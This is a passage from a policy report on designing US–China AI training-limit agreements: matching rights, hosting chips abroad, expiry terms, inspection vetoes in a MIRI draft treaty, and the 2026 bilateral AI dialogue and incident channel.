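
A right to match would give the complying side the lawful, limited response that Iran lacked. If China completed a training run at three times the limit, the United States could do the same once and then return to the limit. China would gain no lasting lead, and neither side would have to end the agreement. But if the right were used repeatedly, the two sides would still be racing, only more slowly, and either could use a false accusation as an excuse to train a larger model.

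A great power would lose more by leaving an agreement if some of its chips were abroad, and this would not require new hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Both powers would have to trust the host country, and it would have to be strong enough to resist pressure from either of them, so few countries would qualify.

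For the expiry date, Finke recommends that members spend the first five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions for loosening the limits. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives everyone a reason to settle the conditions, but it keeps a deadline, and Finke notes that companies could prepare for a burst of training on the day the limits ended. A member that wanted that outcome could refuse to compromise. Without a deadline, however, a member that benefited from the limits could keep them in place after the danger had passed.

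The MIRI draft only partly solves the problem of vetoes over monitoring. Its Council appoints and can recall the head of the inspection body and sets its budget, and either power can veto the body's decisions. That could produce the kind of deadlock that has kept the UN's Iran sanctions committee from meeting. The draft reduces the damage by having the United States and China each run their own verification and requiring the inspection body to give both of them everything it learns. Each power would still have its own information if the other blocked the inspectors, but smaller members would have to rely on what the two chose to tell them.

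### Where US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials are discussing something much more modest. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been launched and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

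Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that even for the incident channel, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to report to the other side.
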